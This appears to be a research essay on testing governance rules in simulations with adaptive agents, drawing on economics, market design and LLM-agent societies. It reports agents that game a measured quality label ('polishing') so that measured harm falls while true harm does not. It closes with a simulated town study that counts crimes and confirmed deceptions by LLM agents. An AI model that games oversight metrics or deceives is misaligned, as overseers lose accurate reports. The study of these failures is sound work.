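| Harm charge ρ | Polishing share | Measured toxicity | True toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 0.122 | 0.395 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.101 | 0.395 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.100 | 0.395 |

Measured toxicity falls as the charge rises, and true toxicity doesn't change, which is the risk described by Goodhart's law.

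Suppose agents chose only between careful and careless work before the charge, and paying it prompted them to look for ways to raise their labels. True toxicity would then rise from 0.345 to about 0.395, whereas the scripted simulation predicts no change. If agents could still choose only between careful and careless work, toxicity would fall to between 0.10 and 0.16. A scripted simulation can therefore be too pessimistic about a rule when agents profit most from doing better work, and too optimistic when they profit most from faking it. If polishing is possible in deployment but missing from the simulated menu, a simulation that lets agents switch strategies will be further from the truth than the scripted one.

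The result also depends on who can detect bad work. If partners paid according to true quality and only the charge used the label, polishing would earn 0.2 − 0.2ρ, slightly less than careful work. With β = 10, more than a third of agents would still polish at ρ = 1, because the difference is too small for them to reliably choose careful work. If the surplus still followed the label but the operator charged for true harm, careful work would be the most profitable strategy once ρ exceeded two thirds. At ρ = 1, true toxicity would be about 0.14.

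### Short-run and long-run effects

If agents adapt slowly, a scripted simulation can predict their early payoffs accurately but get later ones wrong. In the two-strategy example with ρ = 1, initiators lose 0.32 per interaction at first and later earn 0.05. The early losses may matter if agents run out of funds, or their owners withdraw them, before they have adapted.

How long the short run lasts depends on the switching rule. Under the replicator dynamics with ρ = 0.5, toxicity falls from 0.346 to 0.308 after five rounds and to 0.165 after 20, and eventually approaches 0.10. A trial that stopped after five rounds would have measured about a sixth of the final effect.

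Slow adaptation can also hide a danger. In *Growth and collapse*, De Caux, McGroarty and Brede simulated 500 banks that copy each other's strategies. The most important part of a strategy is leverage, which here means the amount a bank invests in a risky asset as a multiple of its own capital. A capital rule limits leverage to 12.5. In each time-step, a bank has a 1% chance of comparing itself with another random bank. If the other bank was more profitable over the previous 100 steps, the first moves its strategy a tenth of the way towards the other's. Occasional random changes introduce new strategies.

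For the first 250 steps of one run, the asset's price mostly followed random trading by outsiders. Then the banks' own demand began to push it up, which made the most leveraged banks the most profitable, and other banks copied them. Over hundreds of thousands of steps, leverage rose slowly and sometimes collapsed when one failure set off others. Most of these cascades were small, but a few spread through the entire system. A 250-step test would have shown little sign of the rising leverage or the cascades.

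De Caux and colleagues left tests of regulation to later work, but they varied how much the outside traders moved the price. Banks took on more leverage in calmer markets. Calm markets had few failures, but the average cascade was larger than in volatile ones. Failures were most common at fairly high volatility and became rarer beyond it, because banks in the most volatile markets had learned to be cautious. In this model, a measure that calmed an extremely volatile market could therefore increase the number of failures. If banks were scripted to keep their leverage fixed, one would expect calmer markets simply to be safer.

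### Why the starting mix can matter

In the SWARM example, what an initiator earns doesn't depend on what other initiators do, so the population ends up at the same mix wherever it starts. The starting mix matters when agents gain by doing what others do. In *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017) describe a tax whose effect continues after it is removed. Two populations of Q-learners choose between options A and B. If both choose A, the first earns 10 and the second earns 2. If both choose B, the first earns 5 and the second earns 4. If they choose differently, they earn nothing. At the start, only 5% of the first population and 14% of the second choose A.

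A flat tax takes the same share of every payoff, so it doesn't change which option is better. But it shrinks the difference between the options' payoffs, and Q-learners choose more randomly when that difference is small. An 80% tax on the first population has the same effect on its choices as multiplying its exploration rate by five. The second population pays 50% throughout. With this much randomness, the state in which most agents choose B is no longer stable, and both populations move towards A. When the first population's tax returns to zero, 99.7% of its agents choose A. A pair's combined earnings before tax, calculated from the game's payoffs, have risen from about 7.5 to 8.7.

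Scripted agents would have kept choosing B throughout. A simulation with learning agents could also miss the lasting effect if it began with most agents choosing A, because they would return to A after the tax. Yang and colleagues show that in some games of this type, temporarily making agents choose more randomly can move them out of one state but never back into it. If the state they left was better, a short trial of a tax could do permanent damage.

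### Populations that never settle

Brock and colleagues explain how switching can keep a market's price fluctuating indefinitely. Farmers must decide how much to grow before they know the price. Each can either assume for free that the next price will equal the last one or pay C for an accurate forecast. In one numerical example, demand is 1.5 minus the price, supply is twice the expected price, and the market balances at a price of 0.5.

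If every farmer uses the free method and the price starts at 0.51, it then moves to 0.48, 0.54, 0.42, 0.66 and 0.18, with the gap from 0.5 doubling each time. The accurate forecast costs 0.1 and is worth buying once the price moves by more than about 0.32 in one step. The fall from 0.66 to 0.18 is large enough, so farmers buy the forecast and the price returns close to 0.5. Near 0.5 the free method works just as well, so farmers stop paying and the swings begin again. When β is high but finite, the swings can become chaotic, meaning they follow no repeating pattern even though nothing in the model is random.

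A governance rule can change the cost that starts this process. Under the paper's stability condition, the price in this example stops settling once β × C exceeds about 1.1. If β is 10, the price settles when the forecast costs 0.1 but not if a tax raises that cost to 0.2. A simulation that permanently assigned half the farmers to each method would show the price settling in both cases.

Forward-looking agents reduce the problem but don't remove it. When farmers chose a method by correctly predicting its profit, rather than by looking at past profit, the price alternated regularly between two values instead of moving chaotically, but the market still became unstable at the same value of β. The set of available methods matters here too. As Brock and colleagues added, one by one, free methods that used older prices, the fluctuations shrank until the price settled.

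Cycles can also arise because each learner's best choice depends on what the others are learning. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) reports that two Q-learners playing rock-paper-scissors circle around the equilibrium without reaching it if neither explores, but both settle if even one of them does. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) shows that when each player has only two actions, two Q-learners always settle as long as both explore. It suggests that the cycles researchers had previously reported in such games were slow convergence. The inspection game in the previous section also has two actions per player, so an agent and an operator who both learned this way would eventually settle, though violations and audits might rise and fall for a long time first.

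Outcomes are less certain in larger games. In *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024), Q-learners that explored too little ended up in one of several states or occasionally cycled, depending on how closely their interests were aligned. Hussain and Belardinelli found that, in randomly generated competitive games on networks, stability depended on how many partners each agent had, not on the total number of agents. Their formula is exact only for games with very many actions, but it matched their experiments on smaller ones. If the result applies to platforms, an operator could add agents safely but might destabilise the population by connecting each agent to more partners.

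*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* points out that most of this theory concerns games that stay the same however the agents play. Suspensions, deposits and reputations change the game, because what an agent does now affects which choices it has later. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying possible failures under such rules than for predicting which ones will occur.

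### Reinforcement learners in policy models

*Policy-Focused Agent-Based Modeling Using RL Behavioral Models* (Osoba, Vardavas and colleagues, 2020) added RL agents to two existing simulations. One was the minority game, in which each agent picks one of two options and wins if fewer than half of the others pick the same one. The 300 ordinary agents already adapted in a limited way. Each had two strategies for choosing based on the last two results, and used whichever would have won more often so far. Together, their choices produced a repeating sequence of winning options. A single RL agent that could see the last three results learned to predict the sequence perfectly.

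The RL agent did not always do so against a new set of opponents drawn from the same distribution. Their choices also followed a repeating pattern, but the winning option at each point could differ, and the agent had learned one particular version. Training it against a new population each time did not solve the problem, because three past results were too few to identify the population it was facing. Osoba and colleagues report that it needed six. So even when the game and its payoffs stay the same, a rule that changes how the other agents behave can make a trained agent's strategy obsolete.

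The other simulation modelled influenza among about 10,000 people in Portland, Oregon. Its ordinary agents decided each year whether to get vaccinated, based on their own past experience and that of people they knew. An RL agent rewarded for avoiding infection stayed healthy in a larger share of seasons than an ordinary agent, by a couple of percentage points. In a smaller minority game, three of the ten players were RL agents. They improved with training, but neither type of agent clearly did better.

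Osoba and colleagues replaced at most a few dozen agents in the influenza model and measured how well those agents did. The small differences might suggest that a simple adaptive rule is nearly as good as a sophisticated learner for those agents, but they don't show what would happen to the epidemic if everyone learned this way. The experiments also didn't introduce a policy and compare how the two kinds of agents responded.

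Evans and colleagues tested a rule on learning agents. Traders repeatedly decided whether to enter a market, which paid well if few others entered and badly if it was crowded. A tax took up to 10% of a trader's reward whenever the trader changed its decision, and a separate learner set the rate to keep the number of entrants steady. The tax reduced the standard deviation of that number at seven of the nine market capacities they tried. With room for 10 traders, it fell from 3.67 to 1.49, but with room for 16 it rose from 1.39 to 1.97. Traders scripted to ignore the tax would have shown no change at any capacity.

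## The view that simulations should work out the strategies themselves

A researcher who accepts the Lucas critique doesn't have to give up simulation. One response is to keep the simulated world, with its markets, taxes and audits, but to work out the agents' strategies afresh under each rule. In the earlier notation, write s\*(g) for the strategies that agents settle on when payoffs guide their choices under rule g. The effect of a rule is then

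Y(g₁, s\*(g₁)) − Y(g₀, s\*(g₀))

This calculation replaces the invariance assumption with the assumption that deployed agents will end up close to the strategies the researcher finds. The two main ways to find those strategies are to calculate an equilibrium from simulated payoffs and to train the agents by reinforcement learning.

### Calculating an equilibrium from simulated payoffs

In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) survey more than twenty years of work on the first approach. They argue that simulation can handle situations too complicated to write down as equations, but that it is in a sense too flexible, because a modeller can produce almost any outcome by choosing how the agents behave. Game theory narrows the possibilities to behaviour that makes sense for the agents themselves.

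The researcher begins by choosing a menu of strategies. A strategy profile assigns one of these strategies to each agent. For each profile tested, the researcher runs the simulation many times and records each agent's average payoff in a table. The researcher then searches the table for an equilibrium and measures outcomes there, such as harm or welfare. Finally, the researcher repeats the procedure with the new rule in force and compares the two equilibria.

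Suppose that two agents share a project, and each can work carefully or take shortcuts. A careful agent with a careless partner earns little, because it has to repair the partner's work. The simulations produce these average payoffs, with the row agent's first:

| No audit | Careful | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Shortcut | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

A shortcut earns 8 instead of 6 if the partner is careful, and 4 instead of 1 if the partner isn't. Both agents therefore take shortcuts and earn 4. The operator now introduces audits, and the fines average 4 per project for an agent that takes shortcuts:

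| Audit | Careful | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| Shortcut | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

With the audit, careful work earns more whatever the partner does, so both agents stop taking shortcuts and each agent's earnings rise from 4 to 6. Agents scripted to take shortcuts would have kept taking them, and their earnings would have fallen from 4 to 0. The scripted simulation therefore wrongly predicts that the audit lowers earnings.

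The payoffs in a real table are estimates from noisy simulation runs. Wellman and colleagues measure how far a profile is from equilibrium by its regret, the most that any agent could gain if it alone changed strategy. If every payoff estimate is within 0.25 of the true value, the estimated regret is within 0.5 of the true regret. That would be accurate enough for the tables above, where the smallest difference between an agent's two options is 1, but not for a game in which the options differ by 0.3.

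The survey's example has three bidders in a series of three auctions, each bidding 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item is worth to it. In 10,000 simulations of each distinct combination of strategies, the average payoff was 51.5 when all three bid 30%. A bidder that alone switched to 50% would earn 44.2, or 28.9 if it switched to 70%, so all three bidding 30% is an equilibrium.

Researchers can also extend the menu of strategies automatically. After finding an equilibrium, they use reinforcement learning to train a new agent against it. If the new agent earns more than the existing strategies, they add its strategy to the menu and solve the game again, stopping when training finds no worthwhile improvement. With policy-space response oracles, a widely used family of methods, researchers can also train the new agent against other mixtures of opponents, because an agent trained only against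 the current equilibrium may do badly against other opponents.

Adding strategies to a simulation can make its predictions worse before the set is complete. Wellman and colleagues describe a game with four strategies in which a researcher starts with one, adds the others in order, and finds an equilibrium at each step. The true regret of these equilibria, meaning the most an agent could gain by switching to any of the four strategies, is 3, 4, 5 and finally 0.

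### Training the agents and the rule-maker together

Reinforcement learning can also replace the payoff table. The best-known early example is *The AI Economist*, which Zheng, Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce released in 2020 and published in revised form in 2022. Its simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. They differ in skill and learn by trial and error to earn money without working too much. A simulated government learns at the same time to set income tax rates that increase the product of equality and productivity.

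Learning on two levels is hard to stabilise because each change in the tax alters what the workers should do, and each change in their behaviour alters which tax is best. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes gradually.

They compared the learned tax with one from a formula associated with the economist Emmanuel Saez. It sets the tax rate on an extra dollar of income at level z to

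τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)·e)

Here G(z) is the weight that society places on an extra dollar for people earning more than z, relative to the average person, and a(z) describes the shape of the income distribution. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income falls when people keep 1% less of each extra dollar. If G is 0 and a is 1.5, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a tax rate of 57%, and an elasticity of 1 gives 40%.

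The Saez formula accounts for behavioural responses only through an estimated elasticity, to which the Lucas critique still applies. In the AI Economist, the workers learn how to respond to the tax. The learned tax scored 16% higher than the Saez tax on the combined measure of equality and productivity, even though some workers had learned to time their income to reduce their tax.

The 16% figure applies to simulated workers. The government had trained on workers of the same kind, whereas Saez's formula comes from a simpler theory in which people don't trade wood and stone. Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax on people recruited online to play a version of the game for money. With these players, the learned tax only achieved a trade-off between equality and productivity similar to the Saez tax's, although it did better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to the poor.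 A rule trained on simulated agents can fit their habits too closely, and testing it on a different population can reveal this.

Evans and colleagues, whose market-entry tax appeared in the previous section, offer a general framework for this approach, called ADAGE. Its outer layer adjusts the environment, for example by changing a tax rate, and its inner layer consists of agents that adapt to those changes. Evans and colleagues treat the two layers as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and takes the followers' response into account. Each agent's strategy takes the current rule as an input, so an agent can learn how to behave under a range of tax rates. Comparing many versions of a rule therefore takes less computation, though there is no reason to trust the agents' response to a rate far outside that range. The outer layer can act as a government, or it can adjust the simulation's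 settings until the results match real data.

*The LLM Economist*, by Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), uses language models for both the workers and the tax-setter. Up to 100 simulated workers, with personas drawn from US census statistics, choose how much to work. Another model proposes tax rates for the US federal income brackets and revises them based on the results. The models adapt only through the text in their prompts, without retraining. The proposed taxes led to higher total welfare than the Saez formula. The same caution applies as for the AI Economist, because the tax was evaluated on the same simulated workers it was tuned on.

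Neither comparison with Saez measures how wrong a scripted simulation would have been. Measuring that requires testing the same rule on different kinds of agent, and the clearest example comes from financial markets.

### Whether call auctions improve markets

Most stock exchanges match orders continuously, so a trade happens as soon as a buyer's price meets a seller's. In a periodic call auction, the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval and then matches them all at once at a single price. Suppose two sellers ask 8 and 11, two buyers bid 9 and 15, and everyone states their true value. If the buyer at 9 arrives first, a continuous market matches 9 with 8 and then 15 with 11, for a total gain of 5. A call auction collects both bids before matching 15 with 8, for a gain of 7.

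Call auctions also stop latency arbitrage. When a share trades on two exchanges, ordinary traders see the best price across both only after a short delay. A faster trader can notice when a buyer on one exchange is offering more than a seller on the other is asking, and profit by trading with both. A call auction clears all the orders in an interval together, so being slightly faster brings no advantage.

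In 2013 Wah and Wellman simulated such a market with random traders and found that call auctions increased total gains from trade. The University Record, a University of Michigan publication, reported that the researchers recommended regulatory changes to move trading to a central call market.

Duffin and Cartlidge rebuilt the 2013 model with 250 traders and 1,000 runs per setting. With random traders, their results closely matched the original. They then replaced the random traders with the adaptive ZIP traders. In a single continuous market, total gains were about 2.57 million with ZIP traders, 25% more than the 2.05 million with random ones.

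The effect of the rule change also reversed. Among random traders, call auctions produced larger gains than two continuous exchanges with an arbitrageur, if the interval between auctions wasn't too long. Among ZIP traders, they produced smaller gains at every interval tested, though Duffin and Cartlidge show the size of the difference only in a graph. Longer intervals made prices less volatile with random traders and more volatile with ZIP traders. The arbitrageur reduced total gains among random traders, but among ZIP traders it raised them above the level of a single continuous market.

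The reversal has several plausible causes. ZIP traders rely on recent order prices to set their margins, and a call auction hides those prices until the interval ends. They also already wait longer than random traders for a good price, and the model discounts delayed gains, so a gain that takes 500 time steps loses about a quarter of its value. Finally, a call auction has less to correct among ZIP traders. With random traders, who asked for a margin of at most 2,000 on an asset worth about 100,000, roughly 65% of trades in a single continuous market involved someone who would have been priced out at the equilibrium price.

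The 2013 study had also found that splitting a continuous market across two exchanges increased total gains when no arbitrageur was present. Duffin and Cartlidge reversed this finding too, without any learning, just by raising the random traders' maximum margin to 12,000 or more. So part of what looks like an effect of adaptation may come from a badly chosen margin in the script. Running the call auction on random traders with a larger margin would help to separate the two effects.

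### The reply from traders who choose their margins

A defender of call auctions can point out that ZIP is also a rule chosen by a researcher. It adapts within a run, but nobody checked whether it was a trader's best strategy in either kind of market. In *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, Wah and Wellman (2016) chose traders' strategies by their payoffs. They gave traders a menu of 11 strategies, which differed in the range of margins a trader asked for and in how readily it accepted the current price instead of posting its own. They then calculated equilibria separately for each market design, in three environments with different numbers of traders.

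The table gives total gains in equilibrium. The ranges cover every equilibrium found and all the delays and auction intervals above zero that were tried. The last column includes the arbitrageur's profit.

| Traders | Single continuous market | Call auction | Two exchanges with an arbitrageur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10,114–10,383 | 12,403–13,471 | 7,928–11,808 |
| 238 | 136,079–136,140 | 136,961–141,816 | 126,900–135,594 |
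| 58 | 27,482 | 27,665–30,587 | 12,461–29,107 |

Call auctions did better than a single continuous market in every equilibrium. With 24 traders, the advantage over the better continuous equilibrium was between 19% and 30%. Traders in that environment also changed their behaviour when the rule changed, as Lucas would expect. They asked for an average margin of about 1,300 in the continuous market and 680 in the call auction with the shortest interval. Wah and Wellman conclude that their 2013 findings still hold when traders choose strategically.

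The evidence is weaker in the other two environments, where call auctions were ahead by less than 1% at the longest interval. That lead is small compared with the differences between two designs that Wah and Wellman describe as effectively identical, a single market and two exchanges with no delay. The totals for these designs differ by 1.3% with 238 traders and by 7% with 58, which Wah and Wellman attribute to a detail of how traders accept prices. With 58 traders and the longest interval, two exchanges without an arbitrageur also had an equilibrium with total gains of 29,277, above the call auction's 27,665.

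Wah and Wellman looked for settings that reproduced their 2013 results with fixed strategies and started the new analysis from those. This is a fair way to test whether the results hold when agents choose their strategies, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would hold in other markets.

Both studies let traders adapt, but they disagree about call auctions. Traders in the 2016 study choose among fixed ranges of margins and do not learn from prices during a run, while the ZIP traders learn during a run but cannot choose another strategy. Adding ZIP to the 2016 study's strategies and solving for equilibrium under both kinds of market would be a more direct test than either study. ZIP's reversal of the original finding would matter less if traders abandoned ZIP. If they all adopted it, the equilibria found in 2016 would no longer be equilibria.

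A recent replication gives further reason for caution. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026), in *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, tried to rebuild the 2016 model from its published description but found that important details were missing. With help from code the original researchers had released for a later study, they reproduced most of the qualitative patterns, but not the numerical results for markets with a delay.

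Many of the conclusions about splitting a market depended on how the program implemented traders' option to accept the current price when it offers a large enough share of their desired margin. Under another interpretation of that option, splitting the market made trades faster in all experiments and left traders better off in most. Traders used the option in every continuous-market equilibrium that Wah and Wellman report. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues studied continuous exchanges, so their replication does not settle the dispute over call auctions. They note that the main US market regulator has said that existing market simulations are not mature enough to guide its policy.

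### Whether Basel rules make banks safer

Simulations have also reached different conclusions about the Basel rules, international standards that limit how much risk banks can take relative to their capital. The dispute concerns leverage, the ratio of an investor's assets to its own money. An investor with 10 of its own money and 90 of borrowed money has a leverage of 10. If its assets fall by 5%, it has 95 in assets and only 5 of its own, so it must sell 45 to return to a leverage of 10. An investor with the same 10 of its own money but a leverage of 2 would start with assets of 20 and have to sell only 1. Large sales can push the price down further and force other investors to sell.

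In *Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies* (2013), Poledna, Thurner and colleagues simulated investors who borrow to buy an asset when it looks cheap. They compared three policies: a simple cap on leverage, the Basel II rules, and a hypothetical scheme in which banks use options to insure fully against the risk from leverage. Both Basel II and the insurance scheme made defaults less likely than the simple cap did when leverage was low, but more likely when it was high.

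They attribute the harm to synchronised trading. Basel II tightens credit when prices become volatile. If the investor in the example also had to reduce its leverage to 8, it would have to sell 55 instead of 45. The rule restricts other investors at the same time, including those who would otherwise have bought the cheap asset and slowed its fall in price.

Cheng (2020) reaches a more favourable conclusion in the doctoral thesis *Agent-based Models for Analyzing Strategic Adaptations to Government Regulation*. The thesis uses a model of an asset market and a model of a debt market to calculate equilibria under regulation. Cheng finds that Basel rules largely benefit financial stability once banks adapt their strategies, and says that the method answers the Lucas critique "in part".

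The two studies differ in their markets, participants and measures of stability, and any of these differences could explain why their results disagree. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that adaptation turned a harmful rule into a beneficial one. Banks that expect forced sales may borrow less in the first place, which would keep the system in the low-leverage range where Poledna and colleagues also find that Basel II reduces defaults. The two results would then be compatible. A researcher could test this by running either model twice under the same set of rules, once with fixed borrowing strategies and once with strategies recalculated for each rule.

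### Who pays for an emissions rule

*Cap-and-Trade Emissions Regulation* (Cheng, Engel and Wellman, 2019) kept its model the same while changing how some decisions were made. It simulated a US car market with three firms and 14 types of vehicle. In the simulation, clean vehicles earn a firm credits and polluting ones use them up. A hard cap requires each firm to balance its own credits. Cap-and-trade lets firms buy credits from one another, so a firm that can make clean cars cheaply can sell credits to one that makes profitable trucks.

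Cheng and colleagues calculated the equilibrium car prices separately under each rule. Trading raised total welfare compared with the hard cap, but the gains went mostly to the firms. Their profits returned to the unregulated level or higher, while consumers lost heavily.

Prices rose because the firms stopped competing for the same customers. The firm that sold credits stopped making the most polluting trucks, and the main buyer of those credits stopped making low-pollution cars, so each faced less competition for the vehicles it still made. A simulation that kept car prices fixed when the rule changed could have recorded the trade in credits, but it would have missed the price rises that hurt consumers. When the researchers gave each vehicle type to a separate firm, so that no firm could leave one market for another, consumers did better than in any other regulated case.

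The first version of the credit market assumed that firms accept the going price of credits. In a second version, firms could hold back their bids to get a better price, choosing among 12 bidding strategies in equilibrium. Both large firms held back as much as these strategies allowed, so they traded fewer credits and competed more in selling cars. In one setting of this model, the two large firms' total profits were 4.2% and 9.7% lower than in the first version, and the small firm's were 4.9% higher. Consumers gained slightly but still bore most of the cost. Unlike the call auction's effect, this finding held when the agents' behaviour changed.

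Its main limits are in the data and assumptions. An industry sponsor supplied the costs and the model of consumer demand, and Ford partly funded the work. Each firm also knows its rivals' exact costs, which probably makes it easier for firms to find the prices that suit them. The welfare measure leaves out environmental benefits.

### Computing cost

The payoff table grows very quickly. In a market with 58 identical traders and 11 strategies, a profile only has to record how many traders use each strategy, but there are still about 290 billion profiles. Wah and Wellman therefore approximated each market as a game with four players, which has only 1,001 profiles. Each player controls one trader and treats each of the other three players as standing for 19 traders. The approximation has worked well in other games, but it is not guaranteed to be accurate in a new one.

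The problem is worse when agents differ from one another. For the market with 14 separate car firms, strategic bidding would have produced 12¹⁴ profiles, or about 1.3 quadrillion. Running them at one second each would have taken about 40 million years, and Cheng and colleagues left the case out.

Checking whether a particular profile is an equilibrium takes far less computation than finding one, because a researcher needs to simulate only that profile and the ones in which a single agent switches strategy. For 14 firms with 12 strategies each, that means 154 alternatives. The same test is useful for scripted simulations. Before relying on a result, the researcher can let one agent at a time try each of the other available strategies under the new rule. If an agent earns clearly more by switching, the scripted population is unlikely to stay as it is.

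### More than one equilibrium

In the audit example, suppose the fines average 2.5 per project instead of 4. If the partner is careful, careful work earns 6 and a shortcut earns 5.5. If the partner takes shortcuts, careful work earns 1 and a shortcut earns 1.5. Both agents being careful is now an equilibrium, and so is both taking shortcuts. (In a third, each agent is careful half the time.) The audit might eliminate shortcuts or have no effect on them, and the payoff table doesn't determine which. In a large population whose members copy whatever earns more, the result would depend on whether more than half were careful at the start.

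This is a practical problem in the study by Wah and Wellman. With 58 traders and a delay of 50 time steps, they found two equilibria without the arbitrageur and two with it:

| | Lower equilibrium | Higher equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| No arbitrageur | 18,704 | 29,479 |
| With an arbitrageur, including its profit | 17,243 | 29,107 |

The arbitrageur reduces total gains by about 1% when the higher equilibria are compared, and by 8% when the lower ones are. But if its arrival moved traders from the lower equilibrium to the higher one, total gains would rise by 56%. The study's graphs use the equilibrium with the highest welfare for each design. This treats designs consistently, but a market may not reach its best equilibrium. Wah and Wellman also note that their search could have missed other equilibria. The range across all equilibria found under each rule would be more informative than a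 single figure.

### Strategies missing from the menu

As Wah and Wellman acknowledge, an equilibrium found in a simulation holds only among the strategies the simulation includes. The polishing strategy in the previous section showed how much one missing strategy can matter. A program that searches for new strategies reduces this risk, but it can search only among the actions the simulation allows. For example, it won't find a way to bribe the auditor if the simulated agents can't send messages.

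### Agents that don't reach equilibrium

Adaptive agents may also take a long time to reach an equilibrium or never reach one, as the previous section showed for banks, farmers and some Q-learners. Reinforcement learning does not require calculating an equilibrium, but its result can depend on where training starts and when it stops. Researchers can check whether the result changes when they train from several starting points and for longer.

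Agents may keep making mistakes even after their behavior settles. Wellman and colleagues note that the method works with other definitions of equilibrium, including quantal response equilibrium, in which agents choose better options more often but not always. In its usual form, this is where the logit rule from the previous section settles. With an intensity of choice of 1, the original audit, whose fines averaged 4, raises the share of careful agents from 5% to 87%, instead of from 0% to 100%. The right intensity depends on the agents, so to estimate it for a language model, a researcher would have to observe that model's choices, preferably under more than one rule.

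## The view that simulations should be filled with LLM agents

A researcher has to observe a language model to learn how often it picks the better option, so it may be simpler to put the model itself into the simulation. Proponents argue that if the deployed agents will be language models, an operator should test the rule on language models. The researcher runs the simulation under both rules and directly measures Y(g₀, s₀) and Y(g₁, s₁), in the earlier notation. The researcher does not need to assume that behaviour stays the same, list the possible strategies or assume that agents find an equilibrium.

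LLM agents can also reveal problems that arise only in text. In one of SWARM's companion experiments, the scoring program marked agents down for cautious language, a problem that scripted agents could not have revealed. An LLM agent may also misread a rule, argue with an auditor or find a loophole in the wording of a ban.

### Stand-ins for people and samples of an AI population

Researchers fill simulations with LLM agents for two purposes that are easy to confuse. In some simulations, the agents stand in for people. A government might have language models play drivers to see how the public would react to a fuel tax. The LLM Economist's workers also stood in for people, with personas drawn from US census statistics. In others, the agents are a sample of the AI population that someone wants to govern. A marketplace that expects purchasing agents built on a certain model could test a fee on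 copies of those agents.

An LLM agent that stands in for a person has to behave like one. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes several reasons why LLM agents may not. Language models tend to be too polite and wordy, and they often reduce social groups to stereotypes. Their training data also includes the social science literature, so a simulation may reproduce a well-known finding because the model has memorized it.

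None of these is necessarily a fault in a sample. If the simulated purchasing agents are too polite, so are the deployed ones, and both were trained on the same research. The sample is faulty when the simulated agents differ from the deployed ones in their model, prompt, tools, memory or the other agents they meet. Comparing a simulation with human data won't detect any of these differences. Nor does matching AI behaviour show that a simulation is accurate about human societies. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), which uses recorded LLM behaviour as its reference, gives the same warning.

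### How well LLM agents stand in for people

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used interacting LLM agents to simulate human social behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the results looked believable, and in some studies a language model made that judgement. Most drew their conclusions from a single run. The search ended in March 2025, so the review doesn't cover later work.

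*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison by repeating, with LLM agents, a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Nine open models produced very different levels of cooperation, and the researchers kept the one closest to the human results, a version of Meta's Llama 4. As in the human experiment, cooperation among its agents fell early and then levelled off. But the agents were much more alike than people were. On a regular grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.07 among the agents and 0.17 among people. The agents also responded differently from people to their neighbours' previous moves.

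The experiment included a change of conditions that resembles a new rule. In some games players kept the same neighbours, and in others the organisers reshuffled neighbours every round. The table shows average cooperation in each case.

| Network | People, fixed neighbours | People, reshuffled | LLM agents, fixed neighbours | LLM agents, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 36.8% | 29.2% | 29.1% | 23.8% |
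| Uneven network | 40.5% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 36.1% |

Reshuffling reduced cooperation among people on both networks. Among LLM agents, it reduced cooperation on the grid but raised it on the uneven network, where some players had many more neighbours than others. The simulation got the direction of one effect wrong, even with a model chosen for its match to human data. The simulated figures appear to come from one run per condition, so chance may have contributed to this error.

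*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a simpler intervention. The researchers showed 13,835 GPT-4o mini agents feeds of 40 posts and replaced two or four of the posts with news. They compared the results with a field experiment on YouTube, where raising the share of news in people's feeds by 12.0 percentage points raised its share of their viewing by 16.3 points, or 1.36 points for each point added. Among the agents, the ratio was 1.33 with two news posts and 1.11 with four. The match is worse for four posts, although that increase in news is closer to the one in the field experiment. The field experiment also measured what people watched, whereas the simulation measured which posts the agents liked, shared or commented on and which accounts they followed.

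The intervention that worked best in the simulation has no comparable human test. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed led to 1.62 engagements with news per step, compared with 0.23 when they appeared at random positions. Li and colleagues warn that people scroll through a feed, whereas the model receives all of it in one prompt. Without any intervention, 70% of the agents' actions went to the first three posts. The result may be an artefact of how language models process long prompts, and so may not predict how people would behave. It would still be useful for a platform whose users are LLM agents that receive their feeds in the same way.

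Fitting the agents' output to human data can make their predictions more accurate. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, used ten personas to predict how COVID-19 restrictions affected movement in the United Arab Emirates. Fitting reduced the average error from 78 points to 26. A standard statistical model had an average error of 32, though it did better in three of six categories. However, by Lucas's argument, a correction fitted under past policies may not hold under a new one.

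### One simulated town run with different models

A platform that wants to govern AI agents needs to know how much the choice of model matters, even if its simulated agents don't need to resemble people. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) examines this question in a simulated town. Each version of the town had ten agents, with roles such as scientist, engineer and conflict mediator, and ran for 15 days. The town had more than 40 locations, and the agents had more than 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places. For example, agents could vote only at the town hall. Each agent had a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them.

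Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. Every town had the same roles, rules and starting resources. The agents' instructions prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents still had tools for stealing, punching and burning buildings. They could also propose new rules, which passed with 70% of the vote.

In the table, crimes are completed punches, thefts and arson attacks. The totals for the Grok, Gemini and GPT-5 mini towns come from Angelo's (2026) Fortune report, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*.

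| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
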